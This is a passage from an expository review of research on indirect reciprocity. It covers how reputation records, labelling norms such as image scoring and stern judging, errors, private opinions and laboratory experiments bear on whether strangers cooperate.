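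The observer now has to trust whoever keeps the labels to apply the same rule the observer would have. People also have to agree on the labels. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier work found indirect reciprocity effective only when all relevant information is reliable and public. Otherwise, people who apply the same norm can disagree about one another, and cooperation can break down.

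A label can support cooperation even when the detailed record behind it cannot. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a result by Bhaskar and Thomas about lenders who see what a borrower did in the last *T* periods. A borrower whose only default happened exactly *T* periods ago has as much reason to repay as one who never defaulted, because the default is about to drop off the record. Lenders will therefore lend to this borrower, so the oldest entry carries no penalty and the record is in effect only *T* − 1 periods long. The same argument then applies to each shorter record, until no default carries a penalty.

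If lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in the last *T* periods, they can't pick out the borrower whose default is about to expire, and cooperation becomes possible again. (The result concerns equilibria that survive small private differences in people's payoffs.)

### When a partner's own actions are enough

Clark and colleagues show that people can sometimes cooperate without any context, in which case the regress does not matter. Their result is for a prisoner's dilemma in which both players act at once. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + *g*, where *g* measures the temptation to exploit someone. The cooperator gets −*l*, where *l* measures the loss from being exploited.

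A player's record is the number of times the player has defected, including cooperative acts mistakenly recorded as defections. Under what Clark and colleagues call tolerant trigger strategies, two players cooperate if both have fewer than *K* defections on record, and otherwise both defect. Punishing a defector adds a defection to the punisher's own record, just as cheating would, but a player can accumulate several before others stop cooperating.

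For this to work, players must want to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, even though defecting against either earns them a mark. Let *v* be the future payoff a player loses by getting another mark. Cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile if *v* is greater than *g*, and defecting against a defector is worthwhile if *v* is less than *l*. Because the payoffs differ in this way, the record doesn't have to show which kind of partner a player defected against. Both conditions can hold only if *l* is greater than *g*. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals that mob a predator, which is much less risky for each of them when the others join in.

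In the donation game, *g* and *l* both equal *c*/(*b* − *c*), which puts it exactly on the boundary between games where *l* is greater and games where *g* is greater. For example, if two people can each give the other 3 at a cost of 1, defecting saves 1 whatever the other person does, and mutual cooperation is worth 2. On the scaled payoffs, *g* and *l* are therefore both 0.5, and no value of *v* can be both above and below 0.5. Image scoring had the same difficulty.

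Tolerant trigger strategies in fact need *l* to be greater than *g* by some margin, because the value of a good record depends on how many other people have one. If too few do, a good record isn't worth enough to prevent cheating, so the share with good records must be above *g*. If too many do, a good record becomes so valuable that a player who is one mark away from losing it would rather let a defector exploit them than take the mark. When lives are long and errors rare, this keeps the share from exceeding *l*/(1 + *l*). The full condition is therefore

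*g* < *l*/(1 + *l*).

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2.5, up to 71% of players can have good records. Players cooperate only when both have good records, so they cooperate in at most about 51% of encounters. In the donation game, *l*/(1 + *l*) equals *c*/*b*, which is always smaller than *c*/(*b* − *c*), so these strategies fail however large the benefit.

The choice of *K* also matters. In one example, players live for five rounds on average and 2% of cooperative acts are recorded as defections. If one defection makes a record bad, only 25% of players have good records in the long run. If two defections are needed, the share settles at 99% when everyone starts with a clean record and at 65% when everyone starts with a bad one. A very high *K* would let players with clean records defect several times without consequences.

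Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) prove in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that if records depend only on a player's own actions and *g* is at least as large as *l*, universal defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one in which every player strictly prefers to follow the strategy. Under these payoffs, anyone who finds it worthwhile to cooperate with a cooperator also finds it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector. Each player therefore cooperates with everybody or with nobody, so a bad record goes unpunished. Wolitzky notes that cooperative equilibria still exist here if players can be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but that they are fragile.

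Clark and colleagues show that the problem goes away if records include how each partner acted towards the player in the same encounter. In their system, players stay good after mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Any other outcome makes them bad, even if they were the one exploited, and bad players always defect. An observer who sees that A and B both defected can therefore accept A's defection without looking up B's history. Nearly everyone can cooperate under this system when lives are long and errors are rare, even if *g* and *l* are equal.

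Clark and colleagues call this a second-order record, although it contains less than second-order information usually does. It includes how B treated A, but not how B had treated anyone else. It also requires an encounter in which both people act, which rules out one-way donations because the recipient does nothing.

Records of a player's own actions are also enough if players can walk away from an encounter, giving both a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Nobody gains by walking away from a cooperator, so observers don't have to distinguish justified exits from selfish ones.

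All these results assume that players can't edit their own records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) lets players erase the report of their latest action, but not invent one, much as a restaurant might pay a customer to remove a bad review. Partners can't see how many encounters are missing. Since players can keep their current record by erasing new reports, they cooperate only to improve it, and stop once it can't get better. Players who live long enough therefore defect almost all the time.

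With intermediate lifespans, some cooperation is possible, but the condition on payoffs is reversed. Among equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs, Pei finds cooperation only when *g* is greater than *l*. This again rules out cooperation in the donation game, where the two are equal.

### Threats that players would carry out

Whether a limited record is enough also depends on whether the threat of punishment must be credible. Tewolde and colleagues prove results for two kinds of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by departing from the plan while the others follow it. If nobody departs, no punishment takes place, so it doesn't matter whether players would want to carry it out. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires the plan to be in every player's interest after any possible history, so its threats have to be credible.

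A limited record is enough to make cooperation a Nash equilibrium. Players cooperate if the history they see contains only cooperation, and otherwise defect. That history can be limited to the partner's own encounters in the last *k* rounds if *k* is large enough and the game is likely enough to continue. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each round of punishment. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the expected loss over three rounds of punishment is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, so defecting leaves the player worse off.

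Once someone actually defects, however, following the plan can stop being in the players' interest. Anyone who punishes the defector now has a defection in their own history, so their next partner defects too, and defection spreads. Suppose it has reached nearly everyone when two players with clean histories meet. The plan requires them to cooperate, but each does better by defecting, because their next partners will probably defect whether or not their histories are clean.

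Tewolde and colleagues use labels to make threats credible. Everyone starts good, and a player who defects when all the co-players are good becomes permanently bad. Defecting against a bad player doesn't change anyone's label, so punishment doesn't spread.

Working out these labels from raw actions requires the whole history. The defection that made an agent bad may have happened any number of rounds ago, and whether it counted depends on the co-players' labels at the time. Those labels depend on earlier encounters, back to the first round, when everyone was good. The agents in the experiments saw only three rounds, so only the weaker guarantee applies to them.

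Tewolde and colleagues point out that their label strategy works only with an unbounded history that includes higher-order information. A 2021 result by Clark and colleagues is evidence that some credible threats don't need such a record. In very large populations, their strategies give players a strict incentive to follow them whatever the two records in an encounter are. The records may cover a player's whole life, but they never include what the player's partners did in other encounters.

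## Errors and disagreement about reputations

More context in a record can do harm when observers interpret that context differently. Two observers who use image scoring and see the same refusal always reach the same verdict. Under simple standing or stern judging, they do so only if they also agree about the recipient. If only one thinks the recipient was good, that observer sees the refusal as selfish and the other sees it as justified, so they now disagree about the donor too.

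Whether this can happen depends on whether reputations are public, meaning everyone holds the same opinion of a person, or private, meaning each observer forms their own. As Schmid and colleagues explained in 2021, models with public reputations in effect have a central authority that judges each donor, and everyone adopts its verdict, even when it is wrong.

### One mistake with public reputations

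Suppose 50 people all have good reputations, follow the same rule and meet in random pairs, one pair at a time. A helps B, but the authority mistakes the help for a refusal, so everyone now thinks A is bad. No further mistakes occur.

Under image scoring, every donor gets the same label as the recipient, so the number of people with bad reputations is as likely to rise as to fall. A single mistake has a 1 in 50 chance of eventually giving everyone a bad reputation.

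Under simple standing and stern judging, the bad label stays with A and disappears the next time A is a donor.

Repeated errors are also fairly harmless under these two rules. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, give the condition for stable cooperation as

*b*/*c* > 1 / [(1 − 2*μ*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *ε*)],

where *μ* is the chance of recording the wrong label, *m* the chance that an intended gift fails, and *ε* the chance that a refusal looks like help. If all three are 5%, the benefit has to be only 1.23 times the cost.

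### The same mistake as a private opinion

Now suppose that each person keeps their own opinions and only one observer, O, misreads A's gift. O thinks A is bad and the other 49 people, including A, think A is good. Everyone sees every later action correctly. Three kinds of encounter can change something:

| Next encounter | Chance | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
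| A helps someone | 49 in 2,450 | O thinks A is good again | O thinks A is good again | O thinks A is good again |
| Someone other than O helps A | 48 in 2,450 | No change | No change | O thinks the helper is bad |
| O refuses A | 1 in 2,450 | Everyone thinks O is bad | Everyone except O thinks O is bad | Everyone except O thinks O is bad |

Under image scoring and simple standing, the odds are 49 to 1 that A corrects O's opinion before it affects anyone else. Under stern judging the odds are even, because O also condemns people for helping A, then anyone who helps those people, and so on.

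Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, worked out how such a disagreement ends under each of the leading eight norms. Under simple standing, the population always returns to full agreement, which takes between 49 and 57 encounters on average in a population of 50. Under stern judging, a population of *N* recovers with probability 1 − 1/*N*, which is 98% for 50 people, and takes about 175 encounters when it does. In the other 2% of cases, O ends up thinking everyone else is bad, everyone else thinks O is bad, and they refuse to cooperate with each other from then on.

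A single disagreement therefore rarely ends cooperation, even under stern judging, but new errors may occur long before the disagreement is resolved. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of 50 players, each onlooker had a 90% chance of seeing an action, and anyone who saw it had a 5% chance of misreading it. On average, more than two people misread each action.

### When errors keep coming

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, calculated where opinions settle if everyone is a discriminator and errors keep occurring. Donors sometimes do the opposite of what they intend, and observers sometimes assign the opposite reputation to the one they intend. With both error rates at 10%, the paper's formulas give the following results.

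| Rule | Average share of observers who think well of a person | How opinions are distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 77% | 90% of observers think well of most people, but a minority are widely disliked |
| Image scoring | 50% | 90% think well of half the people, and 10% think well of the other half |
| Stern judging | 50% | About half think well of each person |
| Shunning | 12% | 10% think well of most people |

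Image scoring and stern judging produce the same average reputation, but under image scoring most observers still agree about any given person. Under stern judging, opinions are no better than random at any nonzero error rate.

Suppose 90% of observers think well of a recipient, a donor helps, and each observer has a 10% chance of error. Observers approve of the donor if they thought well of the recipient and made no error, or if they thought badly of the recipient and did make one. That is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of observers. When someone later helps this donor, 75.6% approve of the new helper. Had the donor refused, 18% would approve, which is equally far from half. Each step brings opinion closer to an even split, and nothing moves it back. Under simple standing, any act of help restores approval to 90%, whatever observers thought of the recipient.

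Hilbe and colleagues found that even simple standing loses to defectors when players can change strategies. They let each of the leading eight compete with unconditional helpers and defectors, with a benefit from helping five times its cost. Players usually copied others who earned more, and occasionally one tried a random strategy. Over the long run, players used simple standing 0.5% of the time and stern judging almost never. Defectors made up more than 99% of the population in both cases.

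Under simple standing, a defector with a bad reputation can earn a good one by refusing to help someone else whose reputation is bad. In a population with equal numbers of defectors, unconditional helpers and followers of simple standing, the followers thought well of 31% of the defectors. Defectors gain good reputations this way most often when they are common, so simple standing can rarely displace them.

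Only three of the eight norms sustained any cooperation, all of them third-order norms that close the loophole. Consistent standing was the most successful. It differs from stern judging only when both people are bad, in which case the donor must help to become good. Players used it 89% of the time, but cooperation still rarely exceeded 65% because disagreements took a long time to clear.

Third-order information, which seemed optional when everyone agreed, thus becomes much more valuable when they don't. It still leaves cooperation well short of complete.

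### Missing information

Observers can also lack information without misreading anything. Kim and Murase compare two such cases with public reputations. In the first, nobody sees some donors' actions, and those donors keep their old labels. In the second, the recipient's label is sometimes unavailable, and both the donor and the observers treat the recipient as unknown. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, earlier examined games in which observers as well as donors may not know people's reputations.

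Unseen actions don't change the conditions for cooperation. If observers see half of all actions, helping is only half as likely to change the donor's label, but a label lasts for twice as many encounters. With *b* = 3, a good label is then worth 6 instead of 3, so the expected gain from helping is still 3. This holds only if people stay long enough for someone to judge them again, because a person who has a bad label and expects to leave soon has little reason to help.

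Unavailable labels make cooperation harder. If the label is available with probability *q*, cooperation requires *qb* > *c*, the same condition as for image scoring when donors don't know every score. It also requires donors to help recipients whose labels are unavailable, and observers to condemn anyone who refuses to. A system that has no new information about an agent should therefore keep the agent's last label rather than erase it.

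Kim and Murase also let donors punish bad recipients by giving up *α* of their own payoff to reduce the recipient's by *β*. This relaxes the condition, which now requires only that *q*(*b* + *β*) exceed both *c* and *α*. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 4, a label available one time in seven is almost enough. Donors lose little by threatening punishment because they seldom have to carry it out. If wrong labels or failed gifts are common, however, donors punish so often that everyone can end up worse off than if nobody helped.

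Missing observations matter more when reputations are private, because different people miss different actions. Kim and Murase cite a result that if observers are so few that opinions become independent, no norm can keep cooperation stable in a population where everyone follows it. The outcome may be less severe when reputations and help both come in degrees. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* found that missing observations in such a model mainly affected how quickly opinions settled.

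### Graded scores

Preventing a single action from changing a person's label can limit disagreement. In a 2023 model, Schmid and colleagues applied the leading eight norms to private scores from −5 to +5 instead of simple labels. The scores add a short memory to the record.

Under stern judging, the population then recovered from a single disagreement in about 1.3 encounters per member, even on a shorter scale from −3 to +3. That is roughly 65 encounters for 50 people, compared with 175 for simple labels.

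Schmid and colleagues repeated the competition with defectors and unconditional helpers, using the same error rate and benefit as Hilbe and colleagues. The three norms that had sustained some cooperation now produced cooperation rates of almost 90%, and rates stayed above 80% when observers misread 10% of actions. A fourth norm, which had previously led everyone to judge everyone else bad, also did well. Simple standing and stern judging still failed. Graded scores reduce disagreement, but they don't stop defectors from earning credit by refusing to help one another, so these results still depend on a record of the donor's own standing.

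With a finer scale, it also takes longer to expose someone who turns bad. A person at +5 needs six bad marks to fall below 0, and donors keep helping until then. Cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of levels. But players used consistent standing 89% of the time with two levels and only 46% with three.

A related approach is to leave a reputation alone when the evidence is ambiguous. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, modelled a norm with good, neutral and bad reputations, based on judgements they collected from people. Helping raises the donor's reputation by one level and refusing lowers it by one, except that refusing a bad recipient changes nothing. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, their simulated population came to help good and neutral recipients, and cooperation approached 100%.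 But they assumed public reputations, so the result doesn't show that the norm can withstand disagreement.

### Looking at several actions and forgiving some

Observers can also look at several actions before forming an opinion. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) model observers who each draw a random sample of a person's actions, judge each action separately, and consider the person good if they judge enough of the actions good. The simplest successful version is "look twice, forgive once", in which one good action out of two is enough.

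Observing two actions helps only if the observer is forgiving. If a typical donor's actions look good 96% of the time, an observer who needs only one of the two to look good will think well of the donor with probability 1 − 0.04² = 99.8%. An observer who requires both to look good will think well of the donor with probability 0.96² = 92%, which is worse than the 96% from observing one action.

Under stern judging these differences compound, because observers' opinion of a donor depends on their earlier opinion of the recipient. Michel-Mata and colleagues assumed that 2% of intended gifts fail and that observers misjudge 2% of actions. In their model of a population of discriminators, 50% of opinions are good when observers look at one action, about 32% when they look at two and forgive no bad actions, and 99.8% when they look at two and forgive one. When recipients gained five times what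 donors gave up, the forgiving version was stable against both defectors and unconditional helpers under all four rules, including image scoring.

For image scoring, the trace needs only two of the partner's own actions and no context. The other rules also require each recipient's identity, so that observers can apply their own opinions of those recipients. Agreement on the rule matters less, since cooperation still exceeded 97.5% wherever discriminators took over when some people used image scoring and others used stern judging.

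Forgiveness also lets people cheat a little. Under image scoring with these error rates, someone who refused about 7% of recipients at random would earn slightly more than the forgiving discriminators. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that a few stricter observers can keep such people out. More seriously, a rare forgiving discriminator can't spread among defectors under stern judging, because some defectors have good reputations and receive its help. The method can therefore protect existing cooperation but may not be able to start it.

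More observations are not always better, even when making them carries no penalty. When Michel-Mata and colleagues let the number of actions each observer sees evolve between 2 and 10, the population usually settled on 2. Observers who see more actions judge more accurately and cooperate more with one another, but they also forgive less-informed observers, who refuse to help more often. Seeing more actions was better only when errors were very common or help was very valuable.

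### Supplying agreement

The most direct remedy is to replace private opinions with a shared label, so that stern judging and simple standing can again keep a mistake from spreading. However, a biased or captured authority would then mislead everyone at once. People can also align their opinions by talking to one another, but this gives them opportunities to lie.

Shared opinion can also lead to polarisation and invasions by defectors. In a 2024 model by Cavaliere, Yang, De Dreu and Gross, as summarised by the University of Zurich, giving priority to private information reduced both problems but also limited cooperation. The populations that did best were those whose members combined their own experience with the advice of friends.

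A less centralised option would be to store each action with the recipient's label as the donor saw it when deciding. Observers could then judge a refusal by what the donor knew, even if they now think differently of the recipient. Michel-Mata and colleagues list empathy, which in these models means judging from the donor's point of view, among the mechanisms that can enforce agreement. The system, not the donor, would have to record the label, since donors could otherwise justify any refusal by claiming to have thought badly of the recipient.

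Second-order information is most useful when the donor and later observers use the same reputation for the recipient. Raw actions don't guarantee this, however many the trace contains, so the system has to provide a shared reputation as well as the history of actions.

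## What people and other animals use

People clearly reward others for having helped, but it is much less clear whether they excuse a refusal because the recipient deserved it, as simple standing and stern judging require. If they don't excuse such refusals, the extra context in a longer record does little to support cooperation.

### Rewarding past help

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, turned Nowak and Sigmund's simulation into a game for 79 Swiss students in eight groups. Each student was a donor six times and a recipient six times. Donors could give up 2 Swiss francs so that the recipient got 4. Before deciding, donors saw the recipient's pseudonym and every choice the recipient had made as a donor. They knew the recipient would have no chance to repay them.

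*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reports that recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing in seven of the eight groups. *Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) describes a close repeat with 60 people in six groups, in which scores ran from −5 to +5. Recipients who got money scored 0.92 points above their group's average in the same round, and those who got nothing scored 0.46 points below it. The main test left out eight people who always gave and three who never did, since their choices can't depend on anyone's score.

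The effect has replicated well. *Cooperation through Image Scoring* lists nine earlier variations on the experiment, all of which found it. The original experiment also found that people who seldom gave were choosier about whom they helped, but the replication did not.

People also behave better when a record of their actions will matter later. Milinski describes an experiment by Semmann and colleagues in which 20 groups of six people contributed to a common pool in some rounds and played a helping game in others. Each person had two pseudonyms but used only one in both games. People contributed much more to the pool under that name. A trace can therefore influence behaviour in a different kind of encounter, if the people in the second game can link it to the same person.

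None of this shows whether people take context into account. Somebody with a low image score has usually refused good recipients as well as bad ones, so image scoring and simple standing would mostly lead donors to help the same people.

### Showing everyone the wider record

To test whether people use image scoring or simple standing, Milinski and colleagues ran an experiment in 2001 with 23 groups. Each group had six participants and one extra player, whom the researchers had secretly told to refuse to help every time. The participants therefore had a good reason to refuse to help this player. Others should hold that refusal against a participant if they use image scoring, but not if they use simple standing.

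In 11 groups, donors saw only what their recipients had done. In the other 12, they also saw the past behavior of the people their recipients had helped or refused. According to Milinski, people who refused to help the player who always refused were then refused help themselves, almost as often as image scoring predicted and much more often than simple standing predicted. They also refused other people less often than usual, which makes sense if they were trying to repair their image but would have been pointless if they expected others to excuse them. The extra information had no obvious effect.

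This is good evidence that people do not readily excuse a justified refusal. The culprit refused in every round, so nobody had to follow a long chain of events to see that refusing to help the culprit was fair. It is weaker evidence about what a trace should contain, because all the players had watched all the earlier rounds. Milinski suggests that this is probably why the two kinds of group behaved alike, since players with the shorter record could remember what it left out.

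*Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) controlled the information more tightly. In the experiment, 192 students played 14 rounds at computers and never had the same partner twice. A gift was worth $1.25 to the recipient and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. Depending on the session, donors saw nothing about the recipient, only the recipient's last action, or that action and the previous action of the person it was directed at. Each combination of cost and information had two sessions of 16 people.

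Without any information, donors gave 75% of the time at the low cost and 19% at the high cost. At the high cost, both sessions that showed the last action had more giving than both sessions that showed nothing, and both sessions with the further step had more still. At the low cost, the two sessions with the further step also had the most giving, but showing the last action alone did not clearly increase it.

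The table shows how often donors gave, depending on what they saw.

| What donors saw about the recipient | Gift costs $0.25 | Gift costs $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| **Last action only** | | |
| Gave | 69% | 43% |
| Refused | 58% | 30% |
| **Last action and one step back** | | |
| Gave to someone who had given | 91% | 66% |
| Gave to someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
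| Refused someone who had given | 50% | 29% |

The order of the last four rows is consistent with donors caring about context, but the increase in cooperation came almost entirely from better treatment of people who had given. Overall, people who had refused received gifts about as often when donors saw context as when they didn't (57% against 58% at the low cost, and 31% against 30% at the high cost). At the high cost, people who had refused a refuser were only 3 percentage points more likely to receive a gift than people who had refused a giver. The gap at the low cost was 25 points, but few people refused there, so it could easily be due to chance.

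The same figures show roughly whether giving paid, because each donor's choice became the record that the next donor saw. When donors saw only the last action, giving at the low cost raised the chance of a later gift from 58% to 69%, which was worth about $0.13, less than the $0.25 it cost. When they also saw the further step, giving to a giver raised the chance from 50% to 91%, worth about $0.52, while giving to a refuser raised it from 75% to 80%, worth about $0.06. A self-interested donor should then give to givers and refuse refusers, which is what a stable norm needs. At the high cost, giving to a giver still didn't pay, since it was worth $0.47 and cost $0.75.

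It is less clear why the extra step had this effect. Even people whose record showed that they had given to a refuser received gifts more often than givers whose record showed no context, though the added information hardly counted in their favor. Bolton and colleagues think that people give more when they know that others can tell a justified action from an unjustified one. Each combination was tested in only two sessions, and generosity spread within groups, so some of the difference could also come from groups that happened to be more generous. At the high cost and without any information, people gave 39% of the time if they had just received a gift and 12% if they had not.

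### Letting people ask for more

Donors may not look at extra information even when they can see it, so Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, made people ask for it. Their 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten, and a donor could give up 200 points to give the recipient 250. Donors always saw the recipient's last three choices, in random order. In some groups, they could also pick one of those choices and see what the recipient had seen when making it, which was the last three choices of the person they had helped or refused. Donors could then judge a refusal by what the recipient knew at the time instead of by the refused person's later reputation.

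This context was free in six groups, cost 5 points in another six, and was unavailable in the other four. Donors asked for it in roughly a third of the decisions where they could. Refusals accounted for 62.5% of requests when the context was free and 87.5% when it cost points. Donors asked most often about recipients who had helped one or two times out of three, which suggests that they used the context to decide when a recipient's record was mixed.

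Donors also acted on the answer. When they asked about a refusal, the odds of helping were about 16 times higher if the person refused had never helped in the three choices shown than if that person had always helped. The answer mattered less when they asked about a gift: the odds of helping were just under three times higher if the gift had gone to someone who always helped than if it had gone to someone who never did.

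Here, with real money at stake, only some people acted on a judgement that the refusal was justified. The most common strategy was to look at the recipient's own choices alone. People who used it helped 4% of recipients who had refused three times and 81% of those who had helped three times. A substantial minority responded reliably to context, and all but one of them responded to context about refusals.

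Group averages changed less than individual decisions did. Donors helped 60% of the time with free context, 51% when they had to pay for it and 48% without it. These differences were not statistically significant, but with so few groups the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Helping also declined over the game in groups with costly or missing context, but with free context it stayed steady until the final rounds.

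Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) used a similar game with 140 people in *Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers*. The cost and benefit of helping were the same, and donors again saw three past choices and could buy the context for a small price. Donors could also pay 50 to hurt a recipient. In eight groups this took 250 from the recipient, and in the other six the recipient lost nothing. People helped about 60% of the time in both versions.

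About twice as many participants used strategies based on image scores as used strategies based on standing. Those who used standing, which takes context into account, did not earn more. Among participants who rewarded others without hurting anyone, those who used image scores earned an average of 14.3 units per round when hurting was only symbolic and 14.8 when it did damage. Those who used standing earned 11.3 and 13.8, respectively.

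The two versions differed more in how much selfish players earned. People who never helped earned the most, 23.7, when hurting was only symbolic, but 6.2 when it did damage. In the damaging version, donors hurt recipients in only 3.4% of decisions overall, but hurt consistent defectors in about 13%. Withholding help was not enough to make defection unprofitable in this game, however well informed the donors were.

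In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) examined more closely which information people open and which they use. Their 152 students played more than 50 rounds with computer-run partners. Helping took 100 points from the helper and gave the recipient 300. Participants could open up to four items of information about the recipient's last five choices. Each item showed either what the recipient chose or the record of the recipient's partner in that choice. The most common selection, in 38% of rounds, was two of each.

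People's decisions about whether to help a recipient depended on which information they saw first. If they first learned that the recipient had helped someone, that person's record made no detectable difference to their decision. If they first learned that the recipient had refused to help someone, they were more likely to help the recipient when that person had a poor record. If they first learned that the recipient had dealt with someone who rarely helped, whether the recipient had helped or refused that person made little difference.

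The computer-controlled donors never used context. Most of them helped anyone who had helped in at least three of the last five rounds, so participants who refused a defector could only hurt their own chances of being helped. Their interest in context is therefore more likely a habit they brought to the game than something they learned from it.

### Judging a refusal and deciding whether to help

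Several researchers have asked people directly what they think of a donor, instead of having them play a game. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three such experiments in Japan, each with a different group of 200 people. The scenarios were a restaurant worker asking a colleague to take over a night shift, someone asking a neighbour for personal advice, and a giving game. In each, the person asking is either well liked and helpful or the opposite, and the donor either agrees or refuses.

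Participants rated the person who had agreed or refused on three five-point questions, so totals could range from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The median ratings were as follows.

| Action | Night shift | Advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helps a bad person | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad person | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refuses a good person | 6 | 6 | 8 |

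People clearly distinguished justified refusals from unjustified ones, but their median rating of a justified refusal was exactly at the midpoint of the scale in all three experiments. The ratings formed a single cluster around the midpoint, not the separate high and low clusters expected if half the participants followed simple standing and half followed image scoring. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that most people withhold judgement, though they could not tell whether a middle rating meant "no change" or "don't know".

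A larger experiment, published in 2025, supports "no change". Yamamoto and colleagues collected 1,850 responses to versions of the restaurant story in which the person who agrees or refuses also has a good, bad or unknown reputation. When a worker refused a colleague with a bad reputation, respondents still rated the worker as good if their reputation had been good, and as neutral if it had been unknown. The researchers then modelled a three-level norm based on these ratings. An observer who judges this way needs to know the donor's earlier reputation as well as the recipient's, so people's ordinary judgments seem to draw on third-order information.

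Other forms of punishment show a similar pattern. Milinski notes that in games where people can reward or fine one another, rewarding improves a player's reputation, but fining a defector does not change it.

Tateishi and Imada tested whether people pay more attention to context within their own group. They divided 604 people into two groups by which of two painters they preferred, and asked them to rate donors in 16 situations on a scale from 0 to 100. When the donor and recipient belonged to the same group, participants rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. They rated donors who helped a good recipient about 4 points higher than donors who helped a bad one.

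Group membership changed only the smaller of these effects. When a donor had helped, the recipient's reputation made about 6 points more difference if both people were in the participant's own group than if both were in the other group. When a donor had refused, there was no sign that the effect of the recipient's reputation depended on group, so participants appeared to excuse refusals in the other group as readily as in their own.

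The same participants also said whether they would donate to each donor, and these answers contradicted their ratings. The odds that they would donate to someone who had refused were about three times higher if that person had refused a good recipient than a bad one. This is the reverse of excusing a justified refusal. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation, but they suggest that Japanese participants may have disliked recipients who had donated five times out of five for seeming excessively altruistic. Another possibility is that the recipient's reputation affected how participants saw the donor, since they also preferred to donate to helpers whose recipient had been good. Nothing was at stake in these answers, so they are weak evidence about what people would do with their own money.

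Thinking well of someone is evidently different from deciding to help them, and a neutral opinion leaves the decision especially open. If people feel neutral about someone who refused to help a defector, those who help anyone they don't think badly of will help the refuser. Those who help only people they think well of won't, which makes the refusal as damaging as it would be under image scoring. This may be how people can rate a justified refusal at the midpoint in a questionnaire and still treat the refuser badly in a game.

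### Why the experiments disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as using context. When researchers show the wider record to every donor, their average includes many decisions by donors who had already made up their minds. When donors have to ask for the record, researchers can separately examine the decisions in which donors wanted to see it. For that reason alone, the second method finds a stronger effect. Quite possibly, a minority of donors consistently excuses justified refusals while the average across all donors barely changes.

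Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, argue that such a mixture is just what one should expect. In their model, a donor sees whether the recipient last gave or refused, and whether the recipient's own partner had given or refused before that. That makes four possible records, and a strategy says whether to help in each case, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies. In the stable mixtures that sustain cooperation, at most four of them survive. All four help anyone who last gave, to whomever it was. They differ over people who last refused:

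- help all of them;
- help none of them;
- help only those who had refused a refuser;
- help only those who had refused a giver.

When helpers give up little relative to what recipients gain, the stable mixture contains only people who help everyone and people who refuse only those who turned down a giver. When helpers give up more, all four strategies can coexist. In a laboratory experiment, more than 75% of participants used one of the four, where choosing at random would give 25%, and the mixture changed roughly as predicted with the amount helpers gave up. Two of the four strategies ignore context, so this result does not show that three quarters of people excuse justified refusals. It does suggest that differences between people are a lasting feature of the situation and not just noise.

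Mental effort is another plausible explanation. Each participant in Milinski and colleagues' 2001 experiment played for money while watching six other players and trying to remember what each had done. People rating a scenario only had to think about one donor and one recipient. Tateishi and Imada also made participants correctly answer questions about the recipient's record before continuing, so nobody could overlook it. They suggest testing the effect of mental effort directly. Mental effort is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people in Ule and colleagues' game could pay a small amount to see the context, yet image scorers still outnumbered those who took account of standing.

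Milinski offers a longer-term version of this explanation. Outside the laboratory, people miss many interactions. These gaps can remove the history needed to judge whether a refusal was justified, but they hardly change a person's overall balance of help and refusals. Judging by standing may have failed so often that people got into the habit of keeping a rough score instead, and they may carry that habit into experiments where the necessary information is available.

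The results don't vary consistently with the stakes. Context affected decisions when helping cost a third of its benefit, in Okada and colleagues' experiment, and when it cost four fifths, in Swakman and colleagues'. But when the cost was three fifths, in Bolton and colleagues' experiment, context did little for people who had refused. A higher cost makes people give less and may change which strategies they use, but it doesn't determine whether they can recognise a justified refusal. Group membership explains even less, because it made no difference to how people judged refusals.

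An explicit rule may matter more than any of these. Bolton and colleagues cite the economic historian Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century merchants who did business around the Mediterranean through overseas agents. The merchants wrote to one another about which agents were honest, and agreed never to employ one who had cheated a member of their coalition. If such an agent later traded on his own account, other agents could cheat him without the members counting it as cheating. The members were using second-order information, since they judged an agent's conduct partly by the record of the person he had cheated. Because they shared both the names of the cheats and the rule for dealing with them, they did not have to reconstruct the history behind each case or decide for themselves what it excused.

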